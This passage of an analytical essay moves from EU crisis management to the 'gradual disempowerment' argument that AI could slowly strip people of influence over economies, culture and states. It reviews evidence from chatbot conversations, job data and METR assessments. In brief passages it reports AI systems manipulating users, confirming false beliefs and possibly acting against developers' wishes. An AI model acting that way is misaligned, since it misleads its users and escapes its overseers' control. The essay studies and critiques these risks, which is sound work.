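The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky preferred resilience, arguing in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies do better by learning through trial and error than by trying to prevent every danger. Europe's handling of volcanic ash supports him to some extent. Regulators learned from the week of disruption in 2010, and far fewer flights were cancelled when Grímsvötn erupted a year later. But trial and error works only when people can survive their mistakes and notice them quickly, and a doctor who prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic never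 sees the infection it makes untreatable years later.

Governments have since used "resilience" to mean that citizens and communities should absorb shocks themselves. People usually help one another in the first hours after a disaster, but Boin doubts that this lasts, and points to the residents left behind in New Orleans, who lacked the means to recover by themselves. This use of resilience badly damages the state's legitimacy, because the state appears to abandon people when they most need it, and Boin thinks they will then demand walls. Boin and Lodge, in *Enhancing the EU’s Transboundary Crisis Management Capacity*, are harsher, and call resilience in its current form little more than "a fig leaf for superficial thinking". That criticism is fair of policy documents that use the word without proposing anything, but it does not apply to Wildavsky's argument about learning.

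### A network, a lead agency or a new institution

Governments that want to keep their connections need some way of responding together. They can use a network, in which many bodies cooperate and none commands the others, or a lead-agency model, in which one body takes charge. In 2014, Boin and colleagues compared the two models for the EU, looking at sense-making, coordination and legitimacy. They concluded that the EU has a network because it built its capacities piecemeal and in bursts. They also concluded that the network's shortcomings may make some central leadership necessary, and they expect a hybrid of the two models.

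The four crises offer some evidence for each model. A network brought together by the European Commission and Eurocontrol reopened Europe's airspace in under a week. In the euro crisis, the European Central Bank acted more like a lead agency. It was fast and effective, but many citizens resented decisions they had no say in. These examples don't settle which model works better, because aviation ministers faced a much easier problem than finance ministers did. Bravo-Laguna notes that researchers have done too little work on how such crisis networks operate.

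Both models face a mismatch that Leiden Security and Global Affairs describe, in which crises require joint action but accountability remains national. A German minister who sent masks to Italy in March 2020 would have had to explain any shortage to German voters, and the Italians who benefited could not have voted for the minister.

Boin also considers three ways to establish a lead agency. Governments could give the job to their national crisis organisations, which know how to manage emergencies but have little experience across borders. They could invest in existing international bodies such as NATO and the EU, though the EU's capacities are spread over many agencies and its record is controversial. Or they could build a new institution with respected leaders, real powers and a realistic budget. It could try new methods from the start, but it would take a long time to build and might not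 work.

New bodies have a mixed record. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, funded COVID-19 vaccine candidates quickly because it had its own money and its task threatened no country's sovereignty. The scientific panel on antimicrobial resistance is late, even though it will only give advice. A narrow task and secure funding may therefore matter more than formal authority, but a body with a narrow task can handle only a small part of a crisis. PreventionWeb's *Strategic crisis management in the European Union* describes another hybrid, a European board that would monitor risks, offer training and guide more flexible units closer to the crisis.

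### The TransCrisis ladder

The TransCrisis project proposed several remedies, which Boin and Lodge arrange in four steps of increasing ambition. The project's White Paper, *Dealing with Transboundary Crises in the European Union* by Cabane and Lodge, sets out the drawbacks of each approach.

| Step | Examples of what the EU would do | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve today's ad hoc arrangements | Set up two small support units, one in the Commission and one in the Council, and hold frequent exercises | Slow and inconsistent responses, and summits at which leaders perform for voters at home |
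| 2. Strengthen member states | Agree on how to judge risks, offer an assessment tool, send expert teams, found a crisis management academy | Governments may report only good news and neglect measures that mainly benefit their neighbours |
| 3. Connect national and EU bodies | Write a common framework that defines a European emergency and explains who can do what and how to ask for help | Poorer administrations struggle to take part, and decisions can become gridlocked |
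| 4. Strengthen the EU itself | Create a central crisis hub, give agencies more powers, consider letting the EU take over in extreme cases | One set of rules for very different countries, poor information from below, and weak public consent |

The project's case studies provide more support for the diagnosis than for the remedies. Boin and Lodge repeatedly met national officials who had no idea what help the EU could provide. The Commission had once drawn up an overview of its crisis capacities but never actively shared it or kept it up to date. Boin and Lodge also reported in early 2018 that the EU's civil protection mechanism worked quite well for disasters outside the Union but less well when member states asked for help. This weakness proved serious two years later, when Italy requested masks.

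The case for a common framework draws on the 2011 *E. coli* outbreak in Germany, which killed about 50 people. Scientists wanted to be sure of the source before they named it, while the public wanted to know at once. Europe had no shared procedure for deciding when a finding was certain enough to announce, and the crisis got out of control even though national and EU bodies already had arrangements for working together on food safety. A written framework could have settled in advance when to announce a finding, though it could not have sped up the laboratory work.

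No European government has taken the four steps in order, so nobody can say from experience which ones are worth taking. Cabane and Lodge also explain why the EU can't simply adopt all four. Critics complain that it has too little central authority and too few detailed rules, but also that it is too rigid and ignores useful arrangements outside its own institutions. Addressing the first two complaints tends to make the other two worse. The White Paper therefore recommends a mixed approach that varies by type of crisis, which is sensible but leaves the hardest choices unresolved.

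The hardest of these choices concerns legitimacy. Crisis management creates winners and losers, and Cabane and Lodge ask whether Europeans would accept losses that a supranational authority imposed on them. The alternative is to rely on national authorities and accept a greater likelihood of crises. Boin and Lodge suggest starting the debate about EU emergency powers with an advisory group of politicians, business people, academics and others. They warn against a quick fix like the one the United States adopted after 9/11. The lower steps need less public consent, but Boin and Lodge admit that the lowest will do little for truly transboundary crises.

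### Writing emergency laws in advance

Governments can at least set out in law, before a crisis, who will have special powers and who will check them. *Rethinking legislation to cope with transboundary crisis v2* (de Graaf, Broekema and Bron, 2024) proposes ten elements for such laws, grouped under five headings. The elements draw on the research literature and on a 2020 evaluation of the Safety Regions Act, the Dutch law that organises emergency management by region.

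Under their model, a law would start from risk assessments and link the phases of crisis management, from preparation to recovery. It would allow flexible organisation and cooperation in networks. It would name a facilitator to bring the parties together and also give somebody exceptional power to decide. It would require professional skills and "netcentric" information management, in which all responders share the same information at the same time without waiting for it to move up a chain of command. It would also provide for learning and democratic feedback.

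Combining a facilitator with an exceptional decision-maker is a practical answer to the argument about networks and lead agencies. The network does the work, and the decision-maker can break a deadlock. Democratic feedback gives citizens a way to object to how the decision-maker used that power, which they largely lacked in the euro crisis. The model is based largely on one small, well-organised country and remains a starting point for discussion, which is how de Graaf and colleagues present it.

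A law of this kind would have helped most where authority was split within a country. In Louisiana after Gustav, for example, the power company and the state government each controlled what the other needed. Such a law would help less between countries. The Dutch parliament can decide in advance who may close Dutch schools in a pandemic, but it cannot give anyone the authority to stop Germany from banning mask exports.

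## The argument that AI could gradually disempower people

Crisis networks, lead agencies and emergency laws are useful only if people can direct their own institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could slowly and permanently lose that ability as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over their work in the economy, culture and the state. Companies, ministries and households could bring this about by using AI wherever it is cheaper or better than a person. Most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve deliberate misuse or machines that suddenly seize power, but this one could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

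### The six steps

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system gives people what they want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. Their argument has six steps:

1. People influence large systems such as economies and governments, and these systems give them roughly what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep the systems aligned deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
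3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can worsen the others. Wealth can buy political influence, for instance, which can bring more wealth.
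6. If all the systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people lose influence once institutions no longer need their work. Historians can study how far governments have depended on their citizens, but nobody has observed a modern society without that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to judge how much the dependence matters.

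### How institutions depend on people

A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee, even though the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it may not care about that person. They work because they are paid, and the customer can pay because the customer works too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. The economy therefore serves people largely because they are both its workers and its customers.

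People also steer the economy deliberately through boycotts, strikes, donations and their choice of employer. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the seller needs the customers' money. Deliberate control therefore depends more on the need for human work than the six steps suggest.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. Even a dictator depends on police and soldiers who might refuse an order. A rentier state, by contrast, gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Its rulers can pay the army and the elite without taxing the public, and its citizens tend to take less part in politics.

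Culture depends on people too, because beliefs, customs and art have spread only through human minds. A harmful ideology can attract followers for a long time, but if it ruins the communities that hold it, it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this safeguard is weak, since ideologies have driven people to genocide.

### What changes when AI does the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI can increasingly do both, so when workers lose one task to AI, it may also be able to do the next one they turn to.

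Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force the change. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power, and employers pay social contributions for people but not for software. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would make people less competitive before AI can do the job. One simplified model draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In it, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so workers are doing well shortly before they lose most of their bargaining power.

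One objection is that people will own the AI systems and can spend the profits, but if only a few people own them, most others still lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners might not keep control, because AI systems would make decisions too fast and in too much detail for anyone to oversee. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This comparison only partly supports their view, because the aristocrats lost power to other people. If a few owners directed everything, society would be very unequal, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control of it.

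In culture, AI can already write songs and stories, choose what people see, and act as a friend or therapist. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt it because it is cheap, patient and able to adjust to each user. Ideas could then spread because AI systems reproduce them easily, whether or not the ideas help anyone. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training material for later models. Users could easily bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney illustrates how AI could spread ideas, but it is weaker evidence of the danger, because the harm was small and people did much of the spreading.

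A state's automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders, and better surveillance could help it stop protests before they start. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. Elections could continue while voters and even ministers understood less and less of what they were deciding.

### When fixing one system burdens another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which the economy, culture and the state might be expected to keep one another in check can also do harm. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. But for decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking.

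Their more original claim is that even a successful fix can shift the burden elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government raises €80 billion of its €100 billion budget by taxing people's wages and spending, so it has good reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to work. AI then replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies instead. It pays every citizen a generous income, and taxes on people bring in only €10 billion. Nobody is poor, but citizens now depend on the government's goodwill, because it could ruin any of them by stopping the payments, while a general strike would threaten at most a tenth of its budget.

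The same thing can happen with other fixes. A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct control over the state would reduce that danger but make the state more vulnerable to whoever or whatever shapes their opinions.

Norway is a reasonable counterexample to the tax argument, since it has earned enormous sums from oil and gas and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large independent income, but not that they would survive if the state stopped needing people. A government could also give citizens shares in AI companies instead of monthly payments. Citizens would then be harder to cut off, but their shares would hold their value only as long as the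 state was willing to enforce property rights.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable or even rich, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

An invented economy illustrates the difference. It produces 100 units a year, of which people receive 60 and spend 30 on food, housing and energy. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, and people receive 100 of its 1,000 units. They are two-thirds richer, but this is still relative disempowerment, because their share has fallen from 60 to 10 per cent and the other 90 per cent increasingly determines what the economy produces. If AI-run companies also want the land and energy, they may bid up prices until the same necessities cost 120 units.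 People who receive 100 could then no longer afford them, despite having more money than before.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than before but have little influence on the countries around them. At the extreme of absolute disempowerment, AI systems would produce culture that people could not understand, or would use people as instruments in ideological struggles.

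Neither degree of loss has to be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people who delegate decisions to AI may keep the right and the practical means to take them back. They define disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose any realistic way to restore human influence. This distinguishes a company that uses AI for convenience from one that no longer employs anyone who could do the job.

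In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described another slow route to catastrophe. She contrasts the usual "decisive" scenario, a single overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms add up until they pass a critical threshold. In her example, harms including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights gradually weaken society until a triggering event makes it collapse. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither a triggering event nor a collapse. The economy could grow and the government could run smoothly while people lost control of both, which would make the process harder to notice.

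### Evidence from chatbot conversations

Some evidence comes from what people already hand over to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

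| Possible harm | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The chatbot confirms that a user's family is conspiring against them | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Borrowed value judgements | A user lets the chatbot decide whether a partner is a bad person | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions that do not fit the user's values | A user sends a break-up message that the chatbot wrote | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

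The last column also includes cases in which the potential was only moderate, so the two percentages in a row can't be used to work out how often severe potential led to harm. The sample contained about 720 conversations with signs of false beliefs and 270 with signs of actions that users had reason to regret. One user said of a message the chatbot had drafted, "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice was bad.

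Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. They could not explain the rise. Users may have changed, they may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that trained its chatbot mainly to please users could make the problem worse. The team tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither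 clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged such responses.

The percentages are rough. The grading model came within one level of human graders in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The data also cover only one company's chatbot. Two members of the team worked for that company, which has an interest in low numbers. The other two had helped write the gradual-disempowerment paper, so they had some interest in high ones.

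A larger problem is that the study measures individuals' beliefs and choices, whereas the gradual-disempowerment argument concerns people's collective influence over institutions. Someone with accurate beliefs and firm values can still lose a job to AI and live under a government that no longer needs taxpayers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two are connected because teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the AI supplies much of the judgement in those teams, important work may reflect human values less and less. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from conversations with a chatbot whether it is happening.

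### Missing jobs and labour's share of income

Data on jobs relate more closely to the economic part of the argument. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a report on American white-collar work. RAISE US is a non-profit that helps workers train and change jobs, backed by about two dozen companies and philanthropies (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026). According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer people, and little of it came from layoffs.

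The report names AI only as a possible cause. The number of missing jobs depends on which trend researchers extend, and many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. AI is unlikely to have started the decline, because interest rates had also risen sharply by April 2023 and chatbots could do far less office work then than they can now, but it could well explain more of what followed. Kulveit and colleagues would also expect slow hiring if employers stopped investing in people whose work they thought AI would soon do.

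Even if AI caused the whole gap, the figures would be evidence of lost jobs more than of lost influence. Total American employment rose by about 3.7 million over the same period, so employers still needed people. But the lost junior jobs matter, because people who do not get a first job will not become the experts who could later check or replace an AI system.

Labour's share of income is a broader measure. If AI replaced human work across the economy, workers would receive a smaller share of each year's output. Kulveit and colleagues, using data retrieved in December 2024, describe the American share as remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for more than a century. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for non-farm businesses fell by several percentage points in the decade or so after 2000, long before chatbots were widely used. A further fall would not be enough to show that AI was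 responsible, because monopolies and the movement of factories abroad can also reduce labour's share. A steady share would be only partly reassuring, because managers could keep drawing large salaries while approving decisions that AI had made.

Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures: AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. The figures on chatbots, jobs and income measure none of these. The concept itself also needs work, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define it. The paper warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. For now, the evidence is compatible with both an early stage of gradual disempowerment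 and a society that is adjusting to a useful technology and will keep control of it.

### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios make society far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only reinforcing feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same. They leave out balancing feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room or voters remove a government that has angered them.

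Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and radicals who have lost work or autonomy. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

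If enough people believe that AI is about to take control, they may restrict it before it can. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when reactions to an expected breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI's development. Warnings about gradual disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

This is a fair criticism of any account in which society moves smoothly towards one end, and Kulveit and colleagues do say little about political conflict. But it goes too far to claim that they consider only reinforcing feedback, since they discuss regulation, redistribution, protest and revolution, and give reasons why each might fail. Jedlička's own examples are also mixed. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had mostly short-lived effects, as he admits, and mechanisation continued. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI, but at a time when the studios still needed writers.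 The history is clearer evidence that people resist new technology than that their resistance succeeds, and it fits the idea that workers have power only while somebody needs their work.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that people would coordinate in time. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. The more useful AI becomes, the more companies and governments gain by evading restrictions on it. A country that holds back alone may fall behind, and the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose citizens have the least influence. This is a serious answer to Jedlička's point about divergence, because differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can stay cautious. AI could also give governments more control over what people believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

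People may not recognise what they are losing. They notice when they cannot find work, but culture shapes what they want, so a harmful change in culture may feel like a change of taste, as Sahoo argues in *Memetic Capture* (2026). In a small parallel, most users in the chatbot study who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and rated the conversations highly. If this is right, resistance is most likely over jobs and least likely over culture. Unemployed workers could still lead a movement that also took up the other losses.

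Jedlička concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a revolt interrupted it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people would object while they still had enough power to change course.

### Policy myopia

Governments might also be too busy to act. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible emergencies draw attention and money away from slow losses. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Three processes then reinforce one another:

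- AI systems that compete for attention promote whatever is most dramatic, and governments respond to that even when they know that a quieter problem matters more.
- Repeated emergencies use up the staff and money that prevention needs. Experts on long-term problems leave or move to crisis work, so institutions lose the ability to question what AI recommends.
- AI systems keep pursuing the values that people gave them years earlier, and by then nobody has the skill or standing to change them.

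The first half of this argument is easy to believe. Even without advanced AI, governments left most of the advice on pandemics unused before COVID-19, and attention to antibiotic resistance has come in bursts. The claim that the losses would become irreversible is much less certain. Sahoo supports it with a simulation in which human institutions pass the point of no return after about 18 years. Familiar safeguards, such as formal ways to contest an AI decision, delay this to about 25 years, and separate, protected funding for long-term work delays it to about 38.

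These numbers depend heavily on the model. In its main equation, an institution's capacity to challenge AI shrinks each year by 8 per cent multiplied by the share of decisions it delegates, and by another 9 per cent if the capacity goes unused. An institution that delegates half its decisions and never exercises its own judgement would lose 13 per cent of its capacity a year, or half in about five years. Sahoo took the two rates from studies of outsourcing and fading skills, which is reasonable for a first attempt. But nothing in the equation can make capacity grow, so the model leaves out the possibility that a ministry hires experts after a scandal, or that voters demand it. Jedlička's complaint about missing balancing feedback applies here, because the model assumes the decline it is meant to demonstrate.

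The proposed remedies do not depend on the simulation. Sahoo would give prevention budgets constitutional protection, so that governments could not spend them on a sudden emergency, and would reserve some important decisions for human deliberation even where AI is faster. Both would take money and time that a government under pressure would like to use elsewhere. CEPI, the vaccine coalition whose separate funding let it act early on COVID-19, is a modest precedent for protected budgets.

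## Which conditions gradual disempowerment would meet

Protected budgets and human deliberation are of little use unless governments recognise a slow loss of influence as a problem they must address. The eight conditions help to estimate how likely they are to do so, because the conditions cover both the threat and the institutions that would respond to it.

Crisis researchers have discussed related problems, but none seems to have tested gradual disempowerment against a checklist like this one, so the verdicts below are inferences from the separate literatures on crises and on gradual disempowerment. In their 2020 paper on creeping crises, Boin and colleagues give two examples that overlap with gradual disempowerment: the build-up of personal data in the hands of companies and governments, and the echo chambers and disinformation that came with social media. That paper appeared almost five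 years before Kulveit and colleagues made their argument. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) cite Kulveit and colleagues when explaining why they prefer to plan for emergencies with a clear trigger or tangible harm.

Most of these judgements are also conditional, because gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis. "Met" usually means that the process would meet the condition if it unfolded as Kulveit and colleagues describe. The judgements on authority, information and urgency are exceptions, because they concern existing institutions, which anyone can examine today.

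| Condition | Verdict | Closest past crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed boundaries | Met | Financial crisis |
| No clear start or end | Met | Antibiotic resistance |
| Slow build-up, then rapid escalation | Unknown | Antibiotic resistance |
| Obscure causes | Partly met | Antibiotic resistance |
| Absent authority | Met | Antibiotic resistance |
| Information mismatch | Met | Ash cloud and financial crisis |
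| No ready-made solution | Met | Ash cloud, before 20 April |
| Shared urgency | Not met | Antibiotic resistance |

### Borders, dates, speed and causes

Gradual disempowerment would cross national borders almost from the start, because a developer can sell the same AI model to employers, broadcasters and ministries in dozens of countries. It would also cross functional boundaries, because when employers stop needing workers, governments collect less tax from those workers. The financial crisis is the closest match, but it moved much faster, since a lender could withdraw money overnight and a ministry may take years to replace its staff with AI.

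Gradual disempowerment has no clear starting date. Candidates include the years after 2000, when labour's share of American income started to fall; November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared; and 2023, when white-collar employment began to shrink. Its end is harder to define. Antibiotic resistance has no foreseeable end either, but doctors can measure whether it is getting better or worse. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss that people could never reverse, and a permanent state is hardly a crisis in the ordinary sense. The time condition therefore makes most sense for the years in which people could still change course.

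It is unknown whether a rapid escalation would follow the slow build-up. The argument does not depend on one, and in that respect gradual disempowerment resembles antibiotic resistance, whose forecast death toll rises steadily. There are some hints of a faster phase. In the wage model that Kulveit and colleagues use, pay rises and then collapses. AI research is also speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company that makes Claude in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) But faster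 research would not necessarily lead courts or hospitals to hand over decisions any sooner.

The causes would be only partly obscure. Everyone would know the general mechanism: people choose AI where it is cheaper or better. It would be much harder to tell how much of any particular change was due to AI, as the argument over missing white-collar jobs already shows. Scientists similarly struggle to work out how much antibiotic resistance comes from farms and how much from hospitals. Officials in the 2008 financial crisis were worse off, because they did not know where the losses were.

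### Who is responsible for what

Many bodies have some authority over AI or its effects. Their powers vary between countries, but the usual division in late 2026 is roughly this:

| Body | What it can typically do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulators | Set safety duties and receive reports of serious incidents | Lawful use of safe systems, however widespread |
| Labour authorities | Enforce rules on pay, dismissal and safety at work | Jobs that employers never advertise |
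| Competition authorities | Block mergers and punish abuse of market power | Many rival companies that all replace staff |
| Election authorities | Supervise voting or campaign spending | Whether voters and ministers still understand what they decide |
| AI security institutes | Test models and advise governments | Orders to companies |
| Developers | Change, restrict or withdraw the models they run | Rivals' models, and customers' decisions about staff |

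Much of the newest law concerns incidents. Mengesha and colleagues list three examples: the EU's AI Act has required reports of serious incidents since 2 August 2026, a California law has applied since January 2026, and a New York law will follow in January 2027. Such reports require a specific incident, such as an AI system damaging a power grid. A hundred thousand employers each hiring one fewer graduate would not count as one.

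In a hypothetical country, over a few years, insurers let AI settle claims, local newspapers let it write their articles, and the benefits office lets it decide appeals. The labour inspectorate finds that every dismissal was lawful, the competition authority finds no dominant company, the election authority finds no illegal spending, and the AI regulator finds that every system passed its tests. All four are right, yet a person who loses a benefits appeal now has no official to persuade and no reporter to tell, and is less likely to find colleagues who would strike over it.

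The ten bank supervisors in the earlier example also missed the total, but a regulator could fix that fairly easily by adding up the contracts in dollars. Lost jobs, automated articles and automated appeals have no common unit, so a database of everything in this example would not show how much influence people had left unless somebody first worked out how to measure it.

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would chair it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This gives Britain something close to a body responsible for the whole subject. The committee's task is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", which is broad enough to include the combined effect but does not mention it. Responsibility is less clear below that level. Mengesha and colleagues found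 that the Cabinet Office led Britain's 2026 assessment of its emergency capabilities, but that nobody had named a body to work out across departments what AI emergencies would require.

Many international bodies exist, but they have little authority. The philosopher Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, describes an excess of principles, declarations and advisory bodies that cannot bind anyone and have no hierarchy among them. Within countries, parliaments do have authority, because they can legislate on anything. But they can legislate on antibiotics too, and that general power has not given anyone the job of looking at the total effect.

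### What identifiable makers would settle

A small number of companies make the best AI models, so a government that worries about AI knows whom to question, tax, license or, if it has the legal power, order to stop. The companies are also an obvious source of technical knowledge. Governments dealing with the ash cloud from Eyjafjallajökull lacked this advantage, because no one had made the cloud. The existence of identifiable makers is probably the best reason to think that authority over AI would be easier to establish than authority over a pathogen.

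Blame for gradual disempowerment would be hard to assign. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American AI model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local law can probably be applied to the company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. This case is relatively easy because it involves a patient, an injury and a product. A graduate who gets no job interviews could not show which model was responsible, or whether any was.

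Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes. Insurers and courts cope best when the victims are easy to identify and the harm is easy to price, and worst when the harm is complex, slow and diffuse, as with environmental degradation. Gradual disempowerment, if it is happening, is complex, slow and diffuse.

Antibiotics are a better comparison than volcanoes because, like AI, they have identifiable makers. Governments can regulate every company that produces the drugs, but this has not stopped resistance, which depends on how millions of doctors, farmers and patients use them. Similarly, an AI developer does not decide whether a town council keeps its planning officers. Developers also find it hard to slow down alone. Mengesha and colleagues argue that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint, and note that Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026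 makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals.

### Who holds the facts

Finding out whether people were losing influence would require combining at least three kinds of data. Developers hold the usage data, which show what people ask AI to do and whether they follow its advice. Sharma and colleagues could study conversations with Claude because two of the researchers worked for the company that stored the data. National statistics offices and employers hold the employment data, but official job counts do not record which decisions a worker has handed to software. Developers also hold the internal data on what their unreleased models can do and how fast they are improving. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) conclude that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it fails, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for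 the think tank Chatham House.

METR's assessment is a good illustration, partly because Anthropic gave METR so much access. METR interviewed staff and saw training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts and the company's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research. In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

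Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a better reason than the engine makers' apparent fear of being sued in 2010, because if publishing the evidence helped rivals move faster, it would worsen the problem METR was studying. But withholding such information also benefits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered without seeing what the company removed.

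METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. Publishing everything would not have settled the argument, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together.

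The difference between public and private evidence has mattered in other cases. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on a report from February, drew on internal monitoring results that Anthropic had not published.

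Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed whether AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from the omissions METR notes, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. The most likely explanation for the difference is that evidence about how quickly a company improves its models is more useful to competitors than evidence about misbehaving agents.

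Regulators could read such material in confidence, as bank supervisors read banks' accounts, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full assessment. This would fix one part of the mismatch. But METR was measuring the speed of AI research, so even the full assessment would not show whether workers, voters or readers had less influence than before. The people who could find that out would also need the other two kinds of data.

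### Remedies that nobody has tested

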